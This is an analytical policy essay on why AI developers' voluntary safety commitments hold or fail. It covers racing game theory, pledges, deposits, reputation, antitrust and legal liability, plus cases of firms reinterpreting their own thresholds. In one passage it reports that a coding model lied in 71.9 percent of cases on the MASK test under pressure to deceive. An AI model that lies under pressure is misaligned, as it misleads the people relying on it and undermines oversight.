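| --- | --- | --- |
| Company holds back | 6 | 0 |
| Company races | 10 | 2 |

Each developer earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. In a single quarter, both therefore race and earn 2 each, although each would earn 6 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

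Repetition can change the result. Suppose each company holds back as long as the other does, and races forever after a breach. Let δ, a company's patience, be the value it places today on earning 1 next quarter. Keeping the pact is then worth 6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6/(1 − δ). Breaking it earns 10 now and 2 in every later quarter, which is worth 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that keeping the pact is at least as good if 6 ≥ 10 − 8δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

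If the rival needs k quarters to discover the breach, the cheating company earns 10 in each of those quarters, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. An outsider that never holds back also makes the pact harder to keep. Suppose the outsider takes customers from the two members, so that each earns 4 instead of 6 when both hold back, while a company that races loses nothing to the outsider.

| Situation | Patience needed |
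| --- | --- |
| Rival discovers a breach after one quarter | 0.50 |
| Rival discovers it after two quarters | 0.71 |
| Rival discovers it after a year | 0.84 |
| One quarter, with an outsider racing | 0.75 |
| A year, with an outsider racing | 0.93 |
| The breach wins a lasting lead worth 7 a quarter | No amount is enough |

In the last row, the rival can no longer punish the cheat, who earns more than 6 in every quarter after the breach. A company's patience also depends on how long it expects the race to last. If it thinks the race has a 20 percent chance of ending each quarter, its patience can't exceed 0.8. It would then keep a pact if breaches were discovered within six months, but not if they stayed hidden for a year.

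Racing forever after one breach is also a dangerous punishment, since an evaluator may wrongly accuse a company. If both companies race for only two quarters and then return to the pact, the patience needed to sustain it rises from 0.50 to 0.62. With only one quarter of punishment, the pact fails at any patience below 1.

### Pledges that wait for others

A company may refuse to sign a pledge first because it fears that nobody will follow. A conditional pledge avoids this problem by taking effect only when enough others have signed. Suppose there are four developers, and restraint is worth 6 to each member if all four join, 4 if three join and 1 if only two do. Racing is worth 2. The pledge should then require at least three members. If the threshold is three, the fourth developer may stay out and take the members' customers. Requiring all four prevents this, but it lets any developer block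 the pledge or demand concessions for signing.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to join in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support Russian membership of the World Trade Organization. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target, and faced no penalty. A commitment that takes effect only once enough members join therefore also needs a rule about what happens when one leaves.

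*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models pledges of this kind. Two developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer can either take precautions, which are costly and slow it down, or skip them. A developer that wins by skipping them risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. The model is evolutionary, meaning developers tend to copy strategies that have earned more.

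If skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed and the prize is large, the formulas give three outcomes. When the risk of disaster is above about 83 percent, developers choose safety without any pledge. When it is below 50 percent, they earn more as a group by taking the risk. Between those levels, they would do better as a group by taking precautions, but they skip them anyway.

In a model by Han and colleagues, two developers can commit to safety before a race, and the commitment holds only if both agree. If a developer signs and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down. Developers that never signed go unpunished. Sanctions on all risk-taking did harm when the danger was low, because they suppressed useful innovation. Sanctions limited to broken pledges gave good results throughout the model's short races, but pledges without enforcement were not enough.

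The result supports binding agreements over plain promises, but the model has a serious limitation because a disaster in it destroys the gains of the developer that took the risk and harms no bystanders. A 40 percent chance of catastrophe would therefore count as acceptable if the developers gained on average, so the model can't be used to decide how much freedom to leave developers who refuse to sign.

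### What developers have promised together

In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments to test models for dangerous abilities and protect unreleased model weights. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13 percent.

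Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven of them scored zero. A zero means Wang and colleagues found no public proof of compliance. A company may have good security and a good reason not to describe it, and some of the sixteen hardly develop models. But without public proof, a rival could not tell whether the others were keeping their word. The White House created no way to check, so a broken commitment could have stayed hidden far longer than the year in the table above.

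At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025. A shared deadline that anyone could check probably helped, although several signatories missed it. The promise not to develop or deploy such models was weaker. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its general pause commitment is in tension with it, but neither the other signatories nor the governments at the summit had a formal way to object.

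In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He proposed three steps, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Each developer would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states.

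Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, while Elon Musk replied only that "Dario is right". Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's listing prospectus as saying that the company would take the other steps only if the whole industry did, though Anthropic later postponed one training run on its own.

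Embedded evaluators could make a later pact much easier to keep. If they cut the time needed to discover a breach from a year to three months, the patience needed in the example falls from 0.84 to 0.50. The evaluators would have to be free to tell the other members what they found, which companies don't usually let their auditors do. Musk has also suggested that laboratories test one another's models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Rivals have a strong motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them and to learn trade secrets.

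On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press described it as a plan for the companies to police themselves. The accord's main advantage is its membership. Meta signed even though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued against a coordinated slowdown.

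The Paris call of 9 November has ten corporate signatories, who promise some independent testing, early warnings and the ability to shut systems down. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported on it. According to Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA*, the text contains no sanctions or binding deadlines and does not empower any authority to order a halt.

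### An industry-run standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed a more permanent arrangement, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, who in July 2026 proposed a body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. By September the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

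The body would set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, according to 李's Chinese account of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The body's organisers had not settled who must join or whether it would test models itself, and they did not expect Meta to be in the first group assessed. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so if appointed he would help to judge a company that his own board controls.

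According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, OpenAI said that the proposed model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. But FINRA gets much of its strength from the government. The law generally requires firms that deal in securities with the public to belong to it, so expulsion can end their business. The Securities and Exchange Commission must also approve most changes to FINRA's rules. Without a similar approval requirement, the founders of an AI standards body could agree to lower its standards together, and none of them would have a reason to object.

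| Arrangement | Does it restrict revisions? | Who monitors | What leaving costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | Nobody | Criticism |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No, each company sets its own thresholds | Nobody, though outsiders can read the frameworks | Criticism |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges on evaluators, 2026 | No, but evaluators could report a change | Outside evaluators | Criticism, and suspicion about why the evaluators left |
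| White House Accord, 2026 | Not in any enforceable way | Auditors and board committees | Criticism, and perhaps friction with the White House |
| Paris call, 2026 | No | Nobody with power to act | Criticism |
| Planned standards body | Undecided | Accredited auditors, and perhaps the body itself | Undecided |

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Two older industries set up programmes to police themselves after disasters, with very different results. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. American chemical manufacturers adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

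| | INPO | Responsible Care in its early years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Every American nuclear operator | Members of the main trade association |
| Inspection | About 20 experts spend two weeks at each plant, roughly every two years | Companies report on their own progress |
| Who sees a bad result | The company's chief executive, other operators' chief executives and the insurer | Mainly the company and the association |
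| Who can act on it | The insurer through premiums, and the NRC by closing the plant | The association, which had little appetite for expelling members |

In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the late 1990s the average was below one. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations does not deserve all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident and operators learned from experience.

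In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied pollution from about 3,600 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Members could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing much to earn it. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

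But the same two researchers found that Responsible Care cut accidents by more than two thirds. This is plausibly because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, while much of the harm from lawful pollution falls on neighbours. If so, AI developers might honour a weak joint promise to protect their model weights more readily than one to prevent harm to strangers.

INPO struggled to make plants improve without outside help. For years it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but managers did little. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Joseph Rees tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). As the title suggests, nuclear companies cared about one another's conduct because they expected another serious accident anywhere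 to turn the public against every plant.

The industry's mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Even with these supports, neither INPO nor the NRC noticed in time that acid had eaten through most of the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers discovered the damage in 2002.

AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' worry about an accident at another company, but they compete much more directly. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other their mistakes. An AI standards body would need another way to press developers to join. Insurers could refuse to cover developers outside it, or cloud providers could refuse them computing power, but either step would make it easier for large members to shut out a small competitor.

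### When does a safety pact become a cartel?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among rivals to slow down resembles an agreement to restrict output or innovation, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns. Good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it rested on the claim that competition itself was dangerous.

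This suspicion has some basis. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of colluding for years to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, has accused the leading laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts the need for rules but objects to a few large companies writing them, and Cohere later signed the Paris call.

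Officials treat shared safety work more favorably than a shared slowdown. A 2014 policy statement by the Justice Department and the FTC says that companies can generally exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls the statement a useful model for AI but notes that it doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or release dates. Broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors might have helped, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*.

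Amodei wants the government to issue a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one just to discuss safety, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By 7 October, AI companies had nevertheless asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

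Developers have several ways to reduce the legal risk.

- They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter doesn't stop states or private plaintiffs from suing.
- They can notify the government of a joint research or standards project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This generally limits private plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of three times as much, but it gives little cover to an agreed slowdown.
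- They can seek a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which offers participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power for medical supplies in 2020, but its use for an AI slowdown would be untested.
- They can ask Congress for an exemption, or for a law that imposes the slowdown directly. A law would also bind developers that refuse to sign.

A conditional pledge such as "we will pause if you do" can look like an offer, and a rival that accepts it may have made an illegal agreement. Developers could instead each promise separately not to release a model until an outside evaluator confirms that its safeguards meet a published standard. The length of any delay would depend on each developer's own safeguards, not on an agreed date. But a developer that made this promise would have to keep it even if its rivals refused to, and with close rivals it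 would again lose 25 by pausing.

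## Deposits, penalties and reputation as stakes

A developer that makes a safety promise on its own needs some other reason to keep it when rivals are close. It can create one by putting up something valuable that it loses if it breaks the promise. Economists call this a hostage, after the relatives whom medieval rulers handed over to guarantee treaties. For a company, the hostage can be money in an escrow account, an executive's shares or the company's reputation.

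### From a house sale to a king's hostage

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than his limit, so he can honestly say that he won't raise his offer. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Betting with many people makes this harder, because the seller has to find and pay them all.

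The buyer in this story uses his bet to gain an advantage over the seller. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, was more interested in hostages that help both sides by supporting an exchange. A safety deposit would help both sides in this way if it persuaded engineers and legislators to trust a pledge they would otherwise ignore.

Hostages can also fail. Friedman recounts in *The Hostage Problem* how King Stephen of England held John Marshal's young son William as a guarantee. John broke his word anyway, and Stephen could not bring himself to kill the boy. Stephen had overestimated how much the hostage mattered to John, and after the betrayal Stephen had nothing to gain from killing him. A regulator may also hesitate to take several billion dollars from a leading developer, so automatic forfeiture is safer.

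### How large must the stake be?

Suppose a company posts a deposit D, which it gets back if it keeps its promise. If it breaks the promise, it gains G but loses the deposit with probability p, an average loss of pD. The company therefore keeps its promise if pD > G, which means that D must exceed G/p. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) derives the simplest case, in which forfeiture is certain and the hostage (here, the deposit) only has to be worth more than the gain.

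The judge may also take the deposit from a company that kept its promise. If the chance of this is q, the condition becomes (p − q)D > G. Suppose the judge catches half of all breaches and wrongly punishes one honest company in ten. The deposit then has to be more than 2.5 times the gain, instead of more than twice. If the judge is as likely to punish an honest company as a dishonest one, no deposit is large enough.

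### A deposit against skipping a one-month delay

Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about $6.75 billion a month. Delaying a new model by a month would cost the company only part of this, because customers would keep using the existing models.

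If the new model would have raised revenue by 20 percent, delaying it would lose Anthropic $1.35 billion in sales. Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, so it would lose about $0.56 billion in profit if it could avoid paying for the unused computing. It would lose the full $1.35 billion if it had to pay anyway, which is more realistic because it has about $900 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Rivals might also win customers during the delay, and losing 5 percent of revenue to them for a year would add about $4.05 billion in lost sales.

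| What a month's delay does | Gain from skipping it | Deposit if forfeiture is 90% likely | 50% likely | 20% likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loses sales but saves computing costs | $0.56bn | $0.6bn | $1.1bn | $2.8bn |
| Loses sales and saves nothing | $1.35bn | $1.5bn | $2.7bn | $6.8bn |
| Also loses 5% of revenue to rivals for a year | $5.4bn | $6.0bn | $10.8bn | $27bn |

The 20 percent and 5 percent are assumptions, and nobody outside the company could estimate them well. Still, a useful deposit would probably be in the billions. Anthropic could afford one, since Mowshowitz calculates that it had about $131 billion on hand before its listing. But if a $10.8 billion deposit earned 4 percent in escrow and could have earned 10 percent elsewhere, the company would give up about $650 million a year even if it kept every promise.

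A fixed deposit also becomes too small as the company grows. Small (2026), in *Anthropic Doubles Revenue to Nearly $20B in a Few Months*, reports that Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025. A deposit that was just large enough then would have been about nine times too small ten months later. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, raise the same problem for promises between countries, because AI could bring so much economic growth that sums that look huge today seem trivial later. A deposit set as a percentage of revenue and topped up every quarter would keep pace better.

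A company that loses its whole deposit on the first day has no financial reason to wait out the rest of the month. Schelling recommends dividing a large threat into a series of small ones, which are also easier to believe. In the case shown in the middle of the table's bottom row, the holder could take $360 million for each day the company went ahead without its safeguards.

A penalty that is too small may be worse than none. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini report that when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, and they continued to do so after the fines ended. The parents apparently thought they were paying for the extra time. Managers who regard a deposit as the price of an early release may likewise feel less obliged to wait.

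### Who holds the money, and who gets it?

The holder could be a bank or trust company that neither lends to the developer nor owns its shares. The instructions to the holder should be irrevocable, so that the developer's investors can't pay it to release the money, as the seller could in Schelling's example. A court might still refuse to enforce a private deposit, treating it as a contractual penalty. A law that required the deposit would largely avoid that problem.

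An outside panel should decide whether the company has broken its promise. Schelling advises tying the promise to something people can observe. It is much easier to establish that the company started training before the auditor signed off than that it acted irresponsibly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving auditors deep, secure access to non-public information, so that developers no longer assess themselves. The panel could use these auditors' findings as evidence.

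A large deposit gives the developer a strong reason to influence the tests that trigger its promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises the work of Jonas Schuett, who argues that the high cost of pausing already encourages superficial compliance. The pressure Karnofsky described inside Anthropic arose without any deposit at stake. The panel therefore needs its own tests as well as the power to rule on a breach.

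Whoever receives a forfeited deposit may benefit from a false accusation. Raub, following Williamson, distinguishes the value of a hostage, or pledge, to the giver from its value to the holder. A holder has no reason to unfairly seize a hostage that is worthless to them, but such a hostage also compensates nobody for a real breach. A reasonable compromise is to pay forfeited deposits to the national treasury, or to a fund for people harmed by AI, and give the recipient no say in deciding whether a breach occurred.

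The panel should earn the same fee whatever it decides. Rivals and campaigners who bring a complaint could put down a small deposit and lose it if the panel finds the complaint frivolous. Employees should be exempt, since they are the most likely to know about a breach and may be unable to afford losing a deposit.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Since 1977, American law has required coal companies to post a bond before they start mining. The bond must cover the government's cost of restoring the land if the company fails to, and regulators release it in stages as the company reshapes and replants the site. But the law lets states accept a self-bond from a financially strong company, which is little more than the company's promise to pay.

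Three of the largest self-bonded companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. In May 2015 Wyoming told Alpha that it no longer qualified to self-bond and had to replace $411 million of self-bonds with real security. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August without doing so, and the state settled for a priority claim worth $61 million. Wyoming got a similar claim of $75 million against Arch's $486 million of self-bonds. Each claim covered only about 15 percent of what the company owed. Taxpayers escaped the worst outcome because the companies or their successors later bought outside guarantees.

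An AI developer that merely promised to pay $10 billion after a breach would be posting a self-bond. It would be most tempted to skip a safeguard when it was losing to rivals and running out of money, which is also when it would be least able to pay, so the money has to leave the company's control in advance.

### Enel's missed target

Companies also stake money on environmental promises through sustainability-linked bonds. If the borrower misses a stated target, the interest rate on these bonds rises, usually by only a quarter of a percentage point. Enel, the Italian electricity company that sold the first in 2019, aimed to cut its emissions to 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour by 2023. It got them down only to 160 grams, partly because the Italian government wanted more coal power after Russia cut gas supplies to Italy.

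The penalty took effect automatically, even though the miss was partly outside Enel's control. But an extra quarter of a point on roughly €10 billion of bonds is about €25 million a year, a small sum for a company that earns billions. Julian Kölbel and Adrien-Paul Lambillon found that some issuers of such bonds saved more from the lower interest rates investors accepted at the start than they would pay for missing the target. The extra interest also goes to the bondholders, so they gain financially if the borrower misses its target.

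AI developers may soon be able to issue similar bonds. Amodei said on the day of Anthropic's listing that the company would like to borrow at some point, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). On $10 billion of debt, a quarter-point rise in the interest rate would cost $25 million a year. The rate would have to rise by 2.7 percentage points to offset a gain of $1.35 billion over five years, even if the company were certain to pay.

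### Executives' shares and insurance

A corporate deposit mostly puts other people's money at risk. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10 percent of the company. If Anthropic forfeited a $10.8 billion deposit, each founder would lose roughly $150 million, less than 1 percent of a holding worth about $20 billion.

A clawback, which takes back pay that an executive has already received or been promised, puts the decision-makers' own money at risk. Nasdaq requires listed companies to recover executives' bonuses based on financial results that the company later corrects, even when the executives did nothing wrong. Companies may not reimburse them for the loss. The rule covers accounting errors, but a board can add safety breaches to its own clawback policy.

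Boards tend to be late in using their power to take back executives' pay. Wells Fargo's board took back or cancelled about $69 million of its former chief executive John Stumpf's pay, but only after the public had learned that bank employees were opening accounts without customers' permission. Recovering a bonus would also matter little to a founder with $20 billion in stock. It would be more effective for such a founder to put 5 percent of her shares, worth about $1 billion, in escrow and let an outside panel decide whether she had approved a breach.

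The founders' pledges to give away most of their shares do not serve this purpose. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* describes them as non-binding, and the founders forfeit nothing under them if Anthropic breaks a safety promise. A founder can also sell or give away up to 98 percent of her shares before losing her vote in the company that controls Class F, so she could keep helping to run Anthropic with very little stock left to lose.

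An insurer can create another financial stake by raising its price when a developer weakens a safeguard. But insurance also reduces what the developer loses in an accident. In the earlier pledge example, if an insurer would pay 10 of the 15 in accident losses, the net loss from pausing would rise from 25 to 35, unless the insurer also charged more for going ahead. Insurers have no accident record to base that price on, and some are avoiding the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

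### When reputation is enough

Most developers have only their reputation at stake. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explain when this keeps a company honest. In their model, customers can't judge a product's quality before buying it, so a company can make a quick profit by selling a bad product at a good product's price. Customers then tell one another, and the company loses all its future sales of good products. It stays honest only if the profits it would lose are worth more than the quick gain.

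The company must therefore earn more than it needs to stay in business. If competition pushes prices down to cost, it has no future profits to lose and will cheat. A price war between AI developers would weaken reputation as a safeguard in the same way.

A rough calculation shows how much reputation could matter to Anthropic. PYMNTS gives its adjusted operating margin as 11 percent, which on $81 billion of revenue would be about $8.9 billion a year. If a broken promise permanently cut that profit by 5 percent, and investors discounted future profits at 10 percent a year, the loss would be about $4.5 billion. That loss would deter a breach that gained $1.35 billion but not one that gained $5.4 billion. The adjusted margin is a favorable measure of profit, since Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports an operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter. But a company that expects much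 larger profits later has more to lose.

*Quality-Ensuring Profits*, a later extension of the model, finds that a company may keep quality high even if only a few of its customers would notice a breach, as long as it wants to keep their business.

Large businesses with their own testers could play this role for AI. But they mainly test whether a model does their work well, and they can't easily tell whether thieves could copy its weights.

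### What customers, staff and investors did in 2026

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause on 24 February 2026, and customers did not visibly punish it. By early March its run-rate revenue had passed $19 billion, up from about $14 billion a few weeks before, according to Small. It passed $30 billion in April, and the number of customers spending over $1 million a year doubled to more than 1,000 in under two months (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*). Some customers may have left over the change, but too few to show in figures growing this fast. When growth slowed in the third quarter, Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown mainly to how Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'.

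The dispute with the Pentagon was easier for the public to follow. Anthropic said its exclusion could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Yet its run-rate revenue more than quadrupled between early March and the end of October. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon in late February. The research company Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent in a day, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement. Even so, OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $50 billion in the autumn.

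Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and about $1.5 trillion at its listing in November. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors can react quickly to bad news. A few weeks before the listing, some cut their estimates of the company's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing new financial details (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO*). Investors made no similar cut after the pause promise ended, and some may have welcomed its end.

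Reputation seems to protect a promise best when a breach is public and easy to understand, such as letting the military use a model for surveillance. An amended threshold in a long policy document attracts much less attention. Schelling similarly argued that a person can stake his reputation only if others can see both the promise and the outcome.

### Liability for misleading statements

A company can also owe money for misleading people about its safety work. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue over a false statement of an important fact in a listing prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For other statements, they must show under Rule 10b-5 that the company acted intentionally or recklessly and that the deception caused their loss. If the share price doesn't fall when the truth about a safeguard comes out, investors have little to claim.

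Courts distinguish factual claims from general expressions of good intent, which lawyers call puffery. Hewlett-Packard's investors sued after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, left for violating the ethics code he had publicly promoted. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because the code was aspirational and did not state that everyone was following it. Boeing made a more specific claim after the first 737 MAX crash, when it assured the public that the aircraft was safe. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Boeing already knew of a safety problem with the MCAS software. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the agency's case without admitting wrongdoing.

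Opinions fall between these two. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it proves wrong. It can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A developer that said "we believe our safeguards are adequate" could therefore be liable if it hid its own testers' conclusion that the safeguards were inadequate.

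On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Investors would struggle to sue over this promise. It concerns the future, so it was false only if he did not mean it, and the company decides how much confidence is enough. The public purpose stated in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "responsible development" of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, is no easier to disprove. The prospectus also lists 88 risks, the first being that Anthropic's models have already behaved in unintended and harmful ways, so investors would find it hard to claim they were not warned. Google's 2004 prospectus included the motto "Don't Be Evil", which was not legally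 binding, according to Boston 25 News.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, but it doesn't have to prove intent. Consumers can't sue under Section 5 themselves. The ban would clearly cover a false claim that a chatbot never stores conversations, but not a statement that the company "takes safety seriously", which is too vague to prove false.

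In 2004, the FTC also brought a case against Gateway Learning, a seller of reading courses that had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. The company rented the information to marketers, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it had already collected. The FTC treated that retroactive change as unfair. A developer that weakens a safeguard for future models is in a stronger position than Gateway was, because its customers have given it nothing irretrievable under the old promise.

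These rules give lawyers a reason to keep safety promises vague. Unlike "we will block these requests," the statement "we aim to block these requests" can almost never turn out to be false. Anthropic describes its roadmap as goals rather than hard commitments, which is more honest than making a promise it might not keep but also leaves less to sue over. A deposit agreement could counter this by requiring an executive to certify each quarter which safeguards were active and on which dates. The certificate would be a statement of fact, so the company could be liable for a false one even if its published policy contained only aspirations.

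## Ways around a commitment that cannot be openly changed

A developer that cannot amend a safety commitment may look for a way around it. It can reinterpret the wording, move the dangerous work somewhere the commitment doesn't apply, or change the company that made the promise. If nobody checks, it can break the promise. The harder a commitment is to amend, the more attractive these routes become, so anyone who drafts a strict amendment rule or a covenant has to guard against them.

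Companies have used the same routes to get around commitments to lenders who had expert lawyers. Courts have ruled on several of those disputes, while people have argued about the AI cases mostly in articles and company statements.

### The words stay and their meaning shifts

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a limit on dishonesty as its criterion for deploying a system. The dishonesty rate had to be below 50 percent on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie (xAI 2025). About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a rate of 71.9 percent.

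xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) said the result raised no serious concerns because the model was for coding and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. But the card also acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat. A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objects that the limit had no exception for a model's purpose. Gallagher adds that a loss of control is arguably more dangerous with coding agents, because they act as well as talk.

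xAI's explanation has some merit. The company ran MASK without the software that lets the model act as a coding agent, so the score may reveal little about whether the model lies about its programming work. That is a good reason to choose a better test, but xAI gave it only after the model had failed MASK. The episode became public when a watchdog noticed it, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

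xAI (2025) repeated the limit in December, in a framework written to comply with California's SB 53, which gave the limit some legal force. It lasted about six months. xAI (2026) issued a new framework on 30 June without it, and also without a second limit, under which models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

OpenAI faced a similar dispute in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity capability. Critics read its Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) for any model at that level. According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had intended the requirement to cover only models that could also work on their own for long periods. It conceded that it had no robust way to measure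 that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. OpenAI also denied a claim by Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, that the release broke California law.

OpenAI may well have meant what it said it meant, since people often draft badly. But on that reading, the safeguard depends on an ability that nobody can reliably measure, so it might never apply. OpenAI is more cautious about other thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. The same caution about autonomy would have triggered the safeguards.

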